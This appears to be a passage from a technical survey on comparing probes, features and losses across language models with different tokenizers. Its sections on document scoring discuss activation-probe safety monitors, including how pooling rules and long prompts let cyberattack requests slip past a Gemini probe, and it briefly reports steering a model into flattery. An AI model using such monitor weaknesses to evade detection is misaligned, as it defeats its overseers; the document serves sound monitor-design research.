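A probe's input for a word could be the activation at the word's first token, the activation at its last token, or some combination of the activations at all its tokens. *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference* (Ács, Kádár and Kornai, 2021) compares nine such methods on two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa. Both models have 12 layers and activations of the same size, but their tokenizers split only 58 of 2,800 test words the same way, and 51 of those 58 were single tokens.

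The probes predicted 14 grammatical properties in six languages. The table gives the accuracy for three of them, in percent.

| Property | Model | First piece | Last piece | Average of pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case of Finnish nouns | mBERT | 33.0 | 90.7 | 88.1 |
| | XLM-RoBERTa | 49.6 | 94.4 | 95.7 |
| Gender of French nouns | mBERT | 88.3 | 96.7 | 96.0 |
| | XLM-RoBERTa | 93.3 | 93.5 | 95.2 |
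| Form of English verbs | mBERT | 83.7 | 91.2 | 89.7 |
| | XLM-RoBERTa | 82.7 | 91.0 | 89.0 |

Finnish marks case at the end of the word, so the word's first piece usually doesn't show it. For the gender of French nouns, XLM-RoBERTa led by 5.0 points when the probe used the first piece, but mBERT led by 3.2 when it used the last. With only 200 test sentences per property, each of these gaps has a standard error of two to three points, so the reversal could be due to chance. The choice of method changed individual scores a great deal, but XLM-RoBERTa was slightly ahead with every method when scores were averaged over all 14 properties.

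The first piece of a word did about as well as the last for recognising names of people and places, but worse for parts of speech. The gap on parts of speech is partly specific to XLM-RoBERTa's tokenizer, which puts a marker before every word. For 87 percent of Chinese words this marker is a token of its own, so the first piece is just the marker. Accuracy on Chinese is 92.6 percent at the first piece and 95.3 percent at the last.

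The case for using a word's last piece is stronger in models that generate text. In mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, every token can attend to the whole sentence, so the activation at a word's first piece can include information from later pieces. Ács and colleagues found that the gap between first and last pieces was smaller in the higher layers. In a text-generating model like model A, tokens can't attend to later ones, so the activation at "Ber" can't include information about "lin" in any layer. The last piece is the earliest position at which the model has processed the whole word. Li and Subramani, who mostly study text-generating models, use the last piece in all their models, citing earlier evidence that a word's meaning is found there.

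Using the same probing method for both models can matter more than which method is used. *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) probed mT5, whose tokens are pieces of words, and ByT5, a related model whose tokens are single bytes. Accuracy was 82.6 percent for mT5 and 82.9 for ByT5 when the probe used the last token, and 75.3 and 76.4 when it used the average of all tokens. Using the last token for ByT5 and the average for mT5 would produce a gap of 7.6 points, nearly all of it due to the difference in method.

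Even at the last piece, model A still needs its early layers to combine "Ber" and "lin", so a probe on one of those layers may do better on model B even if the two models represent cities equally well in later layers. Comparing probe scores at several layers would reveal this.

### From token scores to a document score

When the label belongs to a document, researchers usually have a score for each token and need one for the whole text. Let s be the probe's score at a token and b the number of bytes the token covers. For a document of T tokens, four common rules are:

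token mean = (1/T) × Σ s

byte-weighted mean = Σ (b × s) / Σ b

last token = s at token T

maximum = the largest s in the document

The token mean gives more weight to text that the tokenizer splits into more tokens. For example, suppose a probe scores 1 on every French token and 0 elsewhere. Like the French feature in the previous section, it would have a token mean of 0.16 for model A and 0.12 for model B, but a byte-weighted mean of 0.10 for both. In a collection that mixes scripts, the byte-weighted mean gives more weight to scripts that use more bytes for the same content, as described earlier.

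A paper should state exactly how it combines tokens, because the same name can refer to different calculations. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) scores every token and then averages the scores. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) combines the activations into one vector and then scores that vector. For a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, the two orders give the same mean but different maxima. Taking the maximum before scoring keeps the largest value at each position in the activation vector. These values can come from different tokens, so the probe may score a vector that the model never produced.

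The last token depends less on the number of tokens than on how the document ends. If it ends with "in 1989" and no full stop, the probe reads "89" in model A and " 1989" in model B. In *PoolBench*, Agarwal (2026) compared 19 rules on the same passages in three models with different tokenizers. Agarwal measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen passage with the property scores higher than one without it. Averaged over 17 properties, AUROC varied between models by 0.026 with the last token and by less than 0.009 with the token mean. The choice of rule can therefore make the models look more or less alike. Agarwal's results don't show how much of the larger variation comes from the tokenizers, because the models differ in many other ways.

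Studies disagree about which rule detects properties best. In *PoolBench*, the last token did significantly worse than the best rule, averaging 0.764 against 0.780. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) found no advantage for the token mean over the last token in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations to find conversations that could lead to serious harm. The last token did consistently badly, while the token mean and two weighted averages worked best. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that judging the stakes often requires the whole conversation.

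Researchers should also train the probe with the rule they will use to score documents. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that the maximum did worse than the last token in every comparison, but it trained its probes only on last tokens. The result shows that probes trained this way don't transfer well to other positions, but it is little evidence of how well the maximum works for a probe trained with it.

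### False positives under the maximum

The maximum suits properties that a single sentence can establish, but each additional token is another chance for a false positive. Suppose the probe flags a document if any token scores above a threshold, and harmless tokens exceed it 0.1 percent of the time, independently of one another. The probability of flagging a harmless document of T tokens is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^T

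If two probes each have a 0.1 percent chance of wrongly flagging any given token, independently of other tokens, the chance of at least one false positive in a document depends on how many tokens it has. A 1,000-byte document with 250 tokens in model A and 208 in model B has a 22.1 percent chance of a false positive with A's probe and an 18.8 percent chance with B's. Model A's probe looks worse, although the two probes are equally reliable on each token.

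Dividing the maximum by the number of bytes doesn't help. It would divide both models' scores for the document by the same 1,000, which leaves the comparison unchanged. It would also distort comparisons across documents of different lengths, because an alarming sentence would count for a tenth as much in a document ten times as long.

It is more promising to choose thresholds that produce equally many false positives per byte. For model B this means a rate of 0.12 percent per token. If false positives were independent, both models would then flag 22.1 percent of harmless documents, but real false positives come in clusters. McKenzie and colleagues found that one of their probes flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery because it contained the word "emergency". If a tokenizer splits such a word, the scores for both pieces may exceed the threshold, but the document is flagged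 only once. If all of model A's false positives came in pairs like this, it would flag only 11.8 percent of documents at the same rate per token.

Calibrating the threshold on whole documents avoids the problem:

1. Collect harmless documents that resemble the ones the probe will be used on.
2. Calculate each document's score with the complete rule, separately for each model.
3. For each model, choose the threshold that 1 percent of these documents exceed.
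4. Compare the share of harmful documents that each model's probe detects at its own threshold.

Both probes now flag 1 percent of harmless documents, however many tokens a document has and however the false positives cluster. If false positives were independent across tokens, achieving this rate on 1,000-byte documents would require a per-token false positive rate of 0.0040 percent for model A and 0.0048 percent for model B, but there is no need to calculate these rates. For example, McKenzie and colleagues report that at a 1 percent false positive rate, their best probe detects 43 percent of high-stakes conversations, while the best language model they prompted or trained for the task detects 55 percent.

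Calibration documents need to be about as long as those the probe will be used on. With the thresholds above, both models would flag 9.6 percent of harmless 10,000-byte documents. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, show how large the effect of length can be in practice. Their probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They chose each threshold using short prompts, then also tested the probes on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

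| Rule | Harmless short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Sum of 20 separate maxima | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0.0% |
| Highest average over 10 neighbouring tokens | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |

The mean fails in the opposite way from the maximum, because a short request for an attack barely changes an average over hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The probes also calculate token scores differently, so the rule doesn't explain every difference in the table. A version of the second probe with fewer maxima flagged only 7.76 percent of harmless long prompts.

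Averaging probe scores over a short window and then taking the maximum works well here, but the window's length is measured in tokens. Kramár and colleagues use windows of 10 tokens, and McKenzie and colleagues tried 40. Ten tokens cover about 40 bytes in model A and 48 in model B. This difference doesn't matter when monitoring a single model, but researchers comparing two should set the window in bytes and weight each token by the number of bytes it covers.

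### Counting labels instead of bytes

Once each word or document has one label, accuracy needs no correction for bytes, and neither does AUROC, which compares pairs of documents.

Accuracy is also often nearly the same for representations that differ a great deal. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. If the activations show the labels clearly, a probe can learn the connection from a few examples and predict the rest confidently, so the message is short.

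In the simpler of their two methods, called online coding, the sender and receiver agree on a type of probe and a way of training it. The sender transmits the first block of labels without any prediction, at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until no labels are left:

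description length = t × log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | activation)

Here t is the number of labels in the first block. The sum covers all later labels, and each label's probability comes from the probe trained on the earlier blocks. Voita and Titov start with 0.1 percent of the data and roughly double the total at each step.

Suppose 1,000 labelled words are half nouns and half verbs, and the sender transmits their labels in blocks of 100, 300 and 600. The first block takes 100 bits for either model. After training on 100 words, model A's probe uses 0.5 bits per label for the second block and model B's uses 0.3. After training on 400 words, both use 0.3 for the last block. The totals are 100 + 150 + 180 = 430 bits for model A and 100 + 90 + 180 = 370 for model B. The final probes predict equally well, but the distinction is easier to learn from model B's activations.

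The denominator should be the number of labels, which gives 0.43 and 0.37 bits per label. The message contains only labels, because the receiver already has the activations. Dividing by tokens would make equal totals look different. If the words take up 6,000 bytes, which is 1,500 tokens for model A and 1,250 for model B, a total of 400 bits for each model would become 0.27 bits per token for A and 0.32 for B. Dividing by bytes would not favour either model on the same text, but the result would depend on what share of the words had labels. Labelling only every other word would halve the bits per byte even if each label were just as hard to predict.

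The probes for both models also need the same labels, in the same order and split into the same blocks, because the description length depends on how much data the probe has been trained on at each step. To compare tasks with different numbers of classes, Voita and Titov divide the number of bits needed to encode the labels without a probe, log₂ K per label for K classes, by the description length. They call this ratio compression.

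The experiments used ELMo, a 2018 language model that predates the widespread use of transformers. The training data had 950,028 words labelled with 45 parts of speech. Encoding those labels using the first layer above the word vectors took 96 kilobits, or about 0.10 bits per label, compared with 5.49 if all 45 labels were treated as equally likely. In a related test, replacing the weights above the word vectors with random ones lowered accuracy at that layer only from 97.8 to 95.7 percent, but raised the description length from 192 to 294 kilobits. Description length also changed less between training runs. Which of the first two layers had higher accuracy depended on the random seed, while their order by description length was always the same. These advantages may well carry over to newer models, but the experiments tested only ELMo.

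### Width, layers and word identity

Two models' probe scores can also differ because their activations have different numbers of dimensions. A linear probe has one weight per dimension for each label, so activations with more dimensions give it more weights with which to fit the training labels. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* uses principal component analysis to reduce both models' activations to 64 dimensions, keeping the directions in which they vary most. This makes the probes the same size, but it can discard a property that shows up only in small variations.

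When models have different numbers of layers, it isn't obvious which layers to compare. For each model, Agarwal tested three candidate layers and chose the one with the best average score on training passages, using the token mean. Applying the same procedure to every model is fairer than using the same layer number. However, it compares each model at its best-scoring candidate layer, so it doesn't show whether the models represent a property at similar depths.

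How easily a probe can recognise individual words is harder to equalise. If a probe can tell that the current word is "Berlin", it can memorise that "Berlin" is a city without the model representing cities as a group. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, test for this by giving each distinct word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising and memorising words. They define

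selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

A linear probe predicting parts of speech from ELMo's representations got 97.2 percent right on the real labels and 71.2 percent on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network got 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network was barely more accurate on the real labels but could memorise far more of the random ones.

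Selectivity can also change a comparison between representations. A linear probe was 97.2 percent accurate on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 percent on its second, but selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may come from words being easier to recognise there. The same could happen between models with different tokenizers. Model B often has a whole word in one token, while model A may end both "Berlin" and "Dublin" with the token "lin" and has to use the earlier piece to tell them apart.

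When comparing probes across tokenizers, researchers should assign the random labels to words. If they assigned them to tokens, "Berlin" and "Dublin" would share a label in model A but not in model B, so the two control tasks would differ. Li and Subramani assigned the labels to word forms in all 25 models. Their probes for a word's base form were often 80 to 100 percent accurate in early layers, but selectivity was close to zero, so memorisation could explain most of that accuracy. For grammatical form, selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6.

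Control tasks are only a partial check. Hewitt and Liang attribute success on random labels to the probe alone, but the probe can succeed only if the activations reveal which word is present. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption after finding that its own method scored 74.5 percent on a control task, even though other tests suggested that this method was the least able to learn a task by itself. Low selectivity may therefore mean that a model preserves word identity well, and it doesn't show that the model fails to represent the property.

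A control task also detects only the shortcut it is built to reproduce. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will help it solve a task directly. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could succeed by recognising position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, so only position can predict them. All 50 probes at the main layers did better than this control.

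Researchers could use the same method to check whether a probe relies on how many tokens a word has. In the example with city names, tokenizer A splits every city name and no other word, so a probe on model A could classify every word correctly by detecting whether the token continues a word. The same approach would be 92 percent accurate on model B. The control would shuffle the labels among words with the same number of tokens. For model A, the labels would stay the same because every two-token word is a city, so the control would also reach 100 percent. Even perfect accuracy on these words therefore couldn't show that model A represents cities. For model B, the control would reach 92 percent, so a probe with 97 percent accuracy would be using information beyond the number of tokens.

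## Measuring both models at the same places in a text

Researchers can avoid rescaling a measurement afterwards by taking it only where both models have just finished reading the same text. An aligned span is a stretch of text that begins and ends at a token boundary in every model compared. "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989." divides into seven aligned spans for tokenizers A and B, because every boundary in B's segmentation is also a boundary in A's. Model A has nine activations per layer for this sentence and model B has seven, but each model has one activation at the end of each span. Researchers can pair these activations one to one, so they don't have to choose between tokens and bytes as the unit.

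### Growing windows until the text matches

Jiralerspong and Bricken needed paired activations to train the crosscoder described earlier. Their algorithm goes through both models' tokens at once:

1. Skip special tokens and tokens that contain only whitespace.
2. Compare the text of the next token in each model. If the two match, pair their activations and move on.
3. If they don't match, start a window at each token. Add the next token to whichever window has the shorter text, and compare again.
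4. Once the texts match, pair the activations at the last token of each window and continue from there.
5. If the texts never match, drop the rest of the sequence.

Suppose one tokenizer keeps "1989" whole and another splits it into "198" and "9". The algorithm compares "1989" with "198" and finds no match. The window with "198" has the shorter text, so the algorithm adds "9" to it. Both windows now contain "1989", and the algorithm pairs the activation at "1989" with the one at "9". It discards the activation at "198".

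The method also works if neither tokenizer keeps the year as one token. Tokenizer A splits "1989" into "19" and "89", while the other tokenizer splits it into "198" and "9". The algorithm extends "19" to "1989" and then extends "198" to "1989". It leaves out the activations at "19" and "198" because neither has a counterpart in the other model.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the algorithm on 1,000 texts with the tokenizers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and it reached the end of 992. Seven of the eight failures were chat conversations, although chat is only half of the data. Two were in Korean, three contained code, and six contained special characters such as curly quotation marks, arrows, emoji or box-drawing characters. With the tokenizers of GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, the algorithm reached the end of 991 texts, and eight of the nine failures contained special characters.

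Ognev and colleagues extended the algorithm to four models. At each step it adds a token to the window with the shortest text, until the text in all four windows matches. Before comparing the texts, it removes differences in capitalisation, spacing and the way Unicode encodes equivalent characters. Each window can hold at most 16 tokens. If the texts don't match within that limit, the algorithm drops the rest of the chunk and starts again on the next one.

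On English educational web pages, this produced 4.0 million matched windows, 93.0 percent of which were a single token in every model. Windows averaged 1.05 to 1.08 tokens, depending on the model. Of 11,505 chunks, 9 failed. This is about a tenth of the failure rate that Jiralerspong and Bricken found, but the texts differ so much that the changes to the algorithm may not be the reason for the lower rate.

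Seven of the nine failures were in Khmer, Hebrew or Lao. Some tokenizers split a character from these scripts between its bytes, and decoding an incomplete character gives a placeholder symbol that matches nothing in the other models. Several such characters in a row can use up all 16 tokens. The other two failures occurred at runs of 17 digits in scientific article identifiers. Qwen3 and Gemma use one token per digit, so a window covering the whole run would need 17 tokens.

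### Keeping the byte boundaries that both tokenizers share

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) use byte positions to find aligned spans, without comparing any text. They record the byte at which each token begins and ends, keep only the boundaries that both tokenizers share, and treat the text between neighbouring boundaries as one span. They then average each model's activations over the tokens in each span.

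The year "1989" is four bytes long. A tokenizer that keeps it whole has boundaries at bytes 0 and 4, and one that splits it into "198" and "9" has boundaries at 0, 3 and 4. They share the boundaries at 0 and 4, so the whole year is one span. For that span, the first model contributes its single activation and the second contributes the average of its activations at "198" and "9".

On ordinary text, the two methods nearly always find the same spans, because a window also closes at the first boundary that the tokenizers share. They differ on difficult text. The byte method cannot fail, because the start and end of a text are always shared boundaries. It can also handle a character split between its bytes, because it doesn't decode anything. Where the tokenizers share no boundary for a long stretch, it produces one very long span. Researchers then get a single average over many tokens instead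 of a gap in the data, so they should check span lengths.

Long spans are rare if the tokenizers usually agree on where tokens end. One measure of agreement is the Jaccard similarity of their boundaries, which is the number of boundaries they share divided by the number that appear in at least one. For tokenizers A and B on the Berlin sentence, this is 7/9, or 0.78, if the end of each token counts as a boundary. *Byte Language Models* (2026) reports high similarity between the tokenizers of Llama, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 on its evaluation text.

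### Counting neurons that behave alike

Dravid and colleagues used aligned spans to look for neurons that behave alike in different models. A neuron here is one number in the middle of a transformer layer's MLP. They took pairs of models of about the same size from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families and ran each pair on about 10 million tokens of the Pile. For a neuron u in one model and a neuron v in the other, they computed the correlation over all N aligned spans:

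r(u, v) = (1/N) × Σ [(u − mean of u) / σ(u)] × [(v − mean of v) / σ(v)]

Here σ is a neuron's standard deviation over the spans. Two neurons count as a match if each has its highest correlation with the other. Dravid and colleagues call these Rosetta Neurons.

The number of matches grew steadily with model size, following

matches = c × (number of neurons)^α

with α between about 0.5 and 0.7. Ten times as many neurons therefore gives between 3.2 and 5 times as many matches, so the matched share of all neurons falls by half or more. The models ranged from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, or 40,000 to 2 million neurons. The pattern also held when Dravid and colleagues kept only neurons with matches in two other families.

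The growth is unlikely to come from the tokenizers. All models within a family use the same tokenizer, so the spans for a given text stay the same from the smallest pair to the largest. The constant c, however, differs between pairs of families, and their tokenizers could be part of the reason.

A shuffling test checks whether matches depend on the models reading the same text. Dravid and colleagues randomly reordered the positions for one model before computing the correlations. Each neuron kept the same set of values, but those values were now paired with the other model's values from different pieces of text. The number of matches fell to roughly 20 to 100 and no longer grew steadily with model size. Some matches remain because the matching rule sets no minimum correlation, so two neurons can be each other's best match even when their correlation is tiny. Dravid and colleagues also ran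 the procedure on untrained networks, which the next section discusses.

The shuffling test would not catch neurons that match because of how the tokenizers split the text. For example, if both models have a neuron that responds to tokens without a space at the start, these neurons respond together wherever both tokenizers split a word at the same place. Full shuffling removes that agreement along with every other kind. A stricter version would swap positions only between spans with the same number of tokens in each model and the same spacing. Matches that remained after this shuffling could be due to segmentation alone.

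Some matched neurons are highly selective. Dravid and colleagues used the activations of one matched neuron in Pythia-6.9B, which responds to JavaScript, to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in several programming languages. Its F1 score was 0.98, compared with 0.09 for an unmatched neuron that also responds to JavaScript. The F1 score combines the share of JavaScript functions that were found with the share of selected functions that were JavaScript. This is a single example, but it suggests that matching across models can find neurons with a clear meaning.

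### Last token or average

Reading the last token and averaging over the span give the same result when a span is one token long in both models. In Ognev and colleagues' data, the choice affects at most 7 percent of spans. The choice matters more for tokenizers A and B. If every boundary in B's segmentation of the million-byte text is also a boundary in A's, there are 208,333 spans, and reading only the last token of each span discards 41,667 of model A's 250,000 activations.

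The last token has two advantages over an average across the span. In a text-generating model, it is the only token in the span at which the model has processed all of the span's text, which is also why researchers often apply probes to the last token of a word. The second advantage is that its activation is one the model computed. An average mixes activations from before and after the model finished processing the span, loses their order, and can produce a vector unlike any the model computes. This matters if researchers feed the average into a sparse autoencoder, because the resulting features are not the same as the average of each token's features. Dravid and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging each neuron's values separately.

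The disadvantage of the last token is that anything the model represents only at earlier tokens is lost. Jiralerspong and Bricken write that they hope the last activation captures the meaning of the whole window. This is plausible for the meaning of a word but not for a feature that responds to the beginning of one, such as the feature for capitalised word fragments described earlier. Suppose a feature has a strength of 6 wherever it is active. In model B, " Berlin" is one token, so every method gives 6. In model A, the result depends on where in the word the feature is active:

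| Active in model A on | Last token | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| " Ber" only | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| "lin" only | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Both tokens | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Reading only the last token misses the feature for word beginnings. Averaging halves the measured strength of both that feature and one that is active only at the end. Taking the maximum treats all three alike, but a span with more tokens is more likely to contain a false activation, as with the document scores in the previous section.

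Missing the first case is an error if the goal is to count everything the autoencoder has learned, but not if the goal is to find out what the two models represent once they have read "Berlin", because the feature has already switched off by then.

Averaging also changes how much a measurement varies. If the activations of a neuron at each of the m tokens in a span have variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ, then

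variance of the average = σ² × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ] / m

With two tokens, the variance is 0.5σ² if the activations are uncorrelated and 0.75σ² if ρ is 0.5. With four tokens and ρ at 0.5, it is 0.625σ². A neuron therefore seems to vary less on words that its model's tokenizer splits into more tokens.

Averaging a neuron's values over a word's tokens can raise or lower the correlation between models. Suppose a neuron in model B carries a signal with variance 1 on every word, and consider the words that tokenizer A splits in two. If the corresponding neuron in model A carries the same signal at the last token and unrelated values with the same variance at the first, the correlation across these words is 1 using the last token and 0.71 using the average. If both of model A's tokens instead carry the signal plus independent noise of variance 1, the correlation is 0.71 using the last token and 0.82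 using the average, because averaging cancels some of the noise.

The result of averaging depends on which tokens are grouped together as well as how many. *Byte Language Models* averaged the loss of byte-level models over the spans of ordinary tokenizers, then over fixed blocks of four bytes, which is close to the average token length of one of those tokenizers. Both methods smoothed the loss, but the blocks left more values near zero and fewer extreme ones. The averages differ because tokens group bytes that belong together, while the blocks divide the text arbitrarily.

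A simple check is to calculate the result with both methods, then again using only spans that are a single token in every model. If the two methods give different results, the result depends on how the researchers combined tokens. A different result on the single-token spans could have another cause, because those spans leave out most numbers and rare words.

### What a high alignment rate shows

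An alignment rate depends on the tokenizers and not on the models' weights. Window matching uses only the text of the tokens, so it would still align 992 of the 1,000 texts if every weight in Llama and Qwen were random. The rate shows that the researchers compared activations at the same places, but those activations can still have little in common.

Ognev and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each model and matched each feature to the most correlated feature in another model's autoencoder, measuring correlation at aligned positions. The median correlation was 0.45. When they matched two autoencoders trained on Qwen3 from different starting weights, the median was 0.77. Differences in autoencoder training therefore explain some of the disagreement between models but apparently not all of it, although they made the Qwen3 comparison only once.

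Features in their shared dictionary correlate more strongly, with a median of 0.79 when each model selects its own features. But a method that makes models select the same features can raise the correlation even if their activations disagree, because it forces many of their zeros to coincide. In SPARC, another design for a shared dictionary, the median is 0.94 when the four models select features together and zero when each selects alone.

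Features that respond to the same text can still play different roles in their models. Ognev and colleagues scored how closely each feature follows the input and how strongly it influences the output, and these scores correlated at only 0.52 and 0.48 between models. Testing whether aligned activations have similar effects requires an intervention. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction in Llama's activations that produces flattery, translated it into Qwen's activations using their crosscoder's shared features, and added it while Qwen was answering. Qwen became flattering in a similar way. At least for flattery, this is stronger evidence of a real correspondence than any alignment rate.

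A high alignment rate can also hide gaps in particular kinds of text:

- **Numbers.** Of the 168 windows in Ognev and colleagues' data with eight or more tokens in some model, 136 were runs of digits. Most of these windows closed, but reading the last token kept only one activation from each.
- **Code.** Window matching skips tokens that contain only whitespace, and in Python, indentation is part of the program. The characters that draw boxes in program output also caused two of the failures between Llama and Qwen.
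- **Some scripts.** Failures are more likely where tokenizers split characters between their bytes. Ognev and colleagues' data were English web pages, so their overall rate says little about a Khmer collection.
- **Chat.** The markers that separate turns are special tokens, so window matching never pairs the activations there.

An alignment failure also removes all the text after it in the same sequence or chunk. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that failures are too rare to prevent them from finding important features, because similar text aligns successfully elsewhere. That argument is reasonable for a search through 100 million pairs of activations, but less reassuring for a comparison of how two models represent Korean or arithmetic. Anyone making such a comparison should report the share of bytes lost for each kind of text.

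### Which measurements to repeat on aligned spans

Correlation compares pairs of values, so it needs aligned spans. Ognev and colleagues include positions where a feature is active in one model but not the other. Leaving these out would hide real disagreements and inflate the correlation.

With aligned spans, activation frequency becomes the share of spans in which a feature is active. This measure agrees between models A and B for all three example features, which no single measure in the section on features did. Across the 208,333 aligned spans, the frequency in both models is 0.240 percent for dates, 12 percent for French and 0.144 percent for "Berlin".

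These are also model B's frequencies per token, because every span is one of its tokens. If researchers compared model A with a model that reads single bytes, the spans would be model A's tokens instead, and the French feature would have a frequency of 16 percent in both models. A frequency on aligned spans therefore depends on which tokenizers are compared, while the byte-weighted share is 10 percent in either comparison. To rank several models, researchers should align them all at once, although each extra tokenizer can remove shared boundaries and make the spans longer. Ognev and colleagues store each span's position in the original text, so they can add a fifth model without changing the data for the first four, and leave out only the spans that the new model's tokenizer cannot match.

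Probe accuracy works on aligned spans if both probes use the same spans for training and testing. In the earlier example with 100 city names, copying labels to tokens gave model A 1,100 labels and model B 1,020. Tokenizer B splits 20 of those names. If tokenizer A also breaks them at the same places, both models have 1,020 labels when aligned spans are used. The 20 names still count twice, so one label per word is still better when probing for a property of words. If a word contains several spans, the probe can read the end of the last span.

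Loss requires different treatment because every token adds to it. Yang, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026), in *CSD*, needed span probabilities to train a small model to imitate a larger one with a different tokenizer. They find spans from the positions of characters, by extending whichever model's stretch of tokens ends earlier until both end at the same place. If one tokenizer has "120" as a single token and the other splits it into "1", "2" and "0", the second model's probability for the span is, by the chain rule, the product of three token probabilities, so

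loss on a span = sum of the losses on all its tokens

In the first section's example, both models have a total loss of 5 bits on the year. Model A's loss is 2 bits on "19" and 3 bits on "89", while model B has a single token for the whole year. Using only the last token's loss would give 3 bits for model A and 5 for model B, and averaging over the tokens would give 2.5 and 5.

To cover the same text, the blocks that two models score must start and end at boundaries shared by both tokenizers. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) compares Llama-3.1 and Qwen3.5 from positions where both tokenizers begin a token, but then scores the next 32 tokens from each tokenizer. As with the 256-token sequences described earlier, these blocks can cover different amounts of text, so even scores per byte would describe partly different text.

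Two models that make the same predictions can still have different losses on a single span. Suppose both give "low" and "lower" a probability of 1/4 each as the next word, and the text continues with "low". If one tokenizer has a token for "lower", the token "low" rules that word out, so it has a probability of 1/4 and a loss of 2 bits. If the other tokenizer splits "lower" into "low" and "er", the token "low" has a probability of 1/2 and a loss of 1 bit. The second model's other bit of loss comes at the next token, which rules out "er". The totals agree over the whole text, so span losses are most reliable when researchers add them up over several neighbouring spans.

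The sum must also include the whitespace tokens that window matching skips. One tokenizer may make a space a separate token while another attaches it to the next word, so leaving out the separate token would remove the loss for that space from only one model's sum.

To measure patched loss, researchers should replace the activations at every token, not just at the ends of spans. Otherwise model A would keep a sixth of its original activations on the million-byte text, while model B would keep none, and model A's autoencoder would seem to do less damage. Researchers should also train each autoencoder on activations from every token. If they trained it only on the ends of aligned spans, its training data would include no activations like the one at " Ber", and its errors there would add to the loss.

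## Testing how much of a difference comes from the tokenizer

A tokenizer can change an internal measurement in two ways. It has a counting effect because it determines how many activations a text produces and how much each stretch of text weighs in an average. It also has a learning effect because it determines what a model is trained to predict, so two models can represent the same words differently even at the ends of aligned spans. Rescaling or alignment may correct the counting effect, but neither can remove the learning effect, because it is already in the weights.

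The learning effect can be large. Lesci and colleagues (2025), cited in Meister's *TokEval* (2026), found that a model can give a string up to 17 times as much probability when it is a single token as when the tokenizer splits it in two. A factor of 17 is about 4.1 bits. If " Berlin" were such a case, a model with a token for it would save about 0.58 bits per byte over the string's seven bytes, and changing the unit would not remove that difference.

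The French feature, for example, had different frequencies per token in models A and B but the same byte-weighted share of 10 percent, so the whole gap was a counting effect. If the byte-weighted shares had been 10 and 9 percent, it would take an experiment to tell whether the remaining one-point difference came from the learning effect, different training data, a different architecture or chance.

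### Models trained alike except for the tokenizer

The most direct approach is to train the same network several times with different tokenizers. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) did this in *TokSuite* with 14 existing tokenizers, including those of GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 2. The models have the same layers, with about a billion parameters outside the vocabulary, and learn from the same mixture of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. They also start from the same random weights. Altıntaş and colleagues merged the 14 vocabularies into one list and gave each entry one starting vector, so a token that appears in two vocabularies starts with the same vector in both models.

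Meister trained the models mentioned in the section on bytes with 44 tokenizers of her own and two existing ones. She kept the vocabulary near 128,000 entries and varied the algorithm that builds it, the rules for splitting text before the algorithm runs, and the text the tokenizer learns from. Schaeffer and Koyejo count 85 tokenizers in the larger released collection, and the TokEval ranges in the table cover all of them.

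| | TokSuite | TokEval |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 259 to about 256,000 | About 128,000 in the paper |
| Same for every model | Number of training tokens | Training documents and their order |
| Still varies | Training text, from about 100 to 471 gigabytes | Training tokens, from 9.0 to 10.5 billion |
| Total parameters | 1.3 to 2.3 billion | 0.98 to 1.60 billion |

*No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (Lopardo, Salim and colleagues, 2026) gives the range for TokSuite's parameters. The differences come entirely from the vocabularies.

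Models with different tokenizers can't be trained on both the same text and the same number of tokens. TokSuite fixes the number of tokens, so the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer processes 4.7 times as much text as the one that reads single bytes. It also learns from much longer contexts, because its training sequences of 4,096 tokens cover about 19,000 bytes, compared with 4,096 bytes for the other model. Altıntaş and colleagues argue that giving every model the same text would be worse, because the models would then train for different numbers of steps. As a check, they trained four models on equal amounts of text. They report that the amount of text affects accuracy on ordinary questions but doesn't explain why some models answer misspelled or oddly formatted questions better than others.

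Meister made the opposite choice, and the number of training tokens differs by up to 17 percent across her models. If a difference in an internal measurement appears in both collections, neither the amount of text nor the number of steps is likely to be the whole cause.

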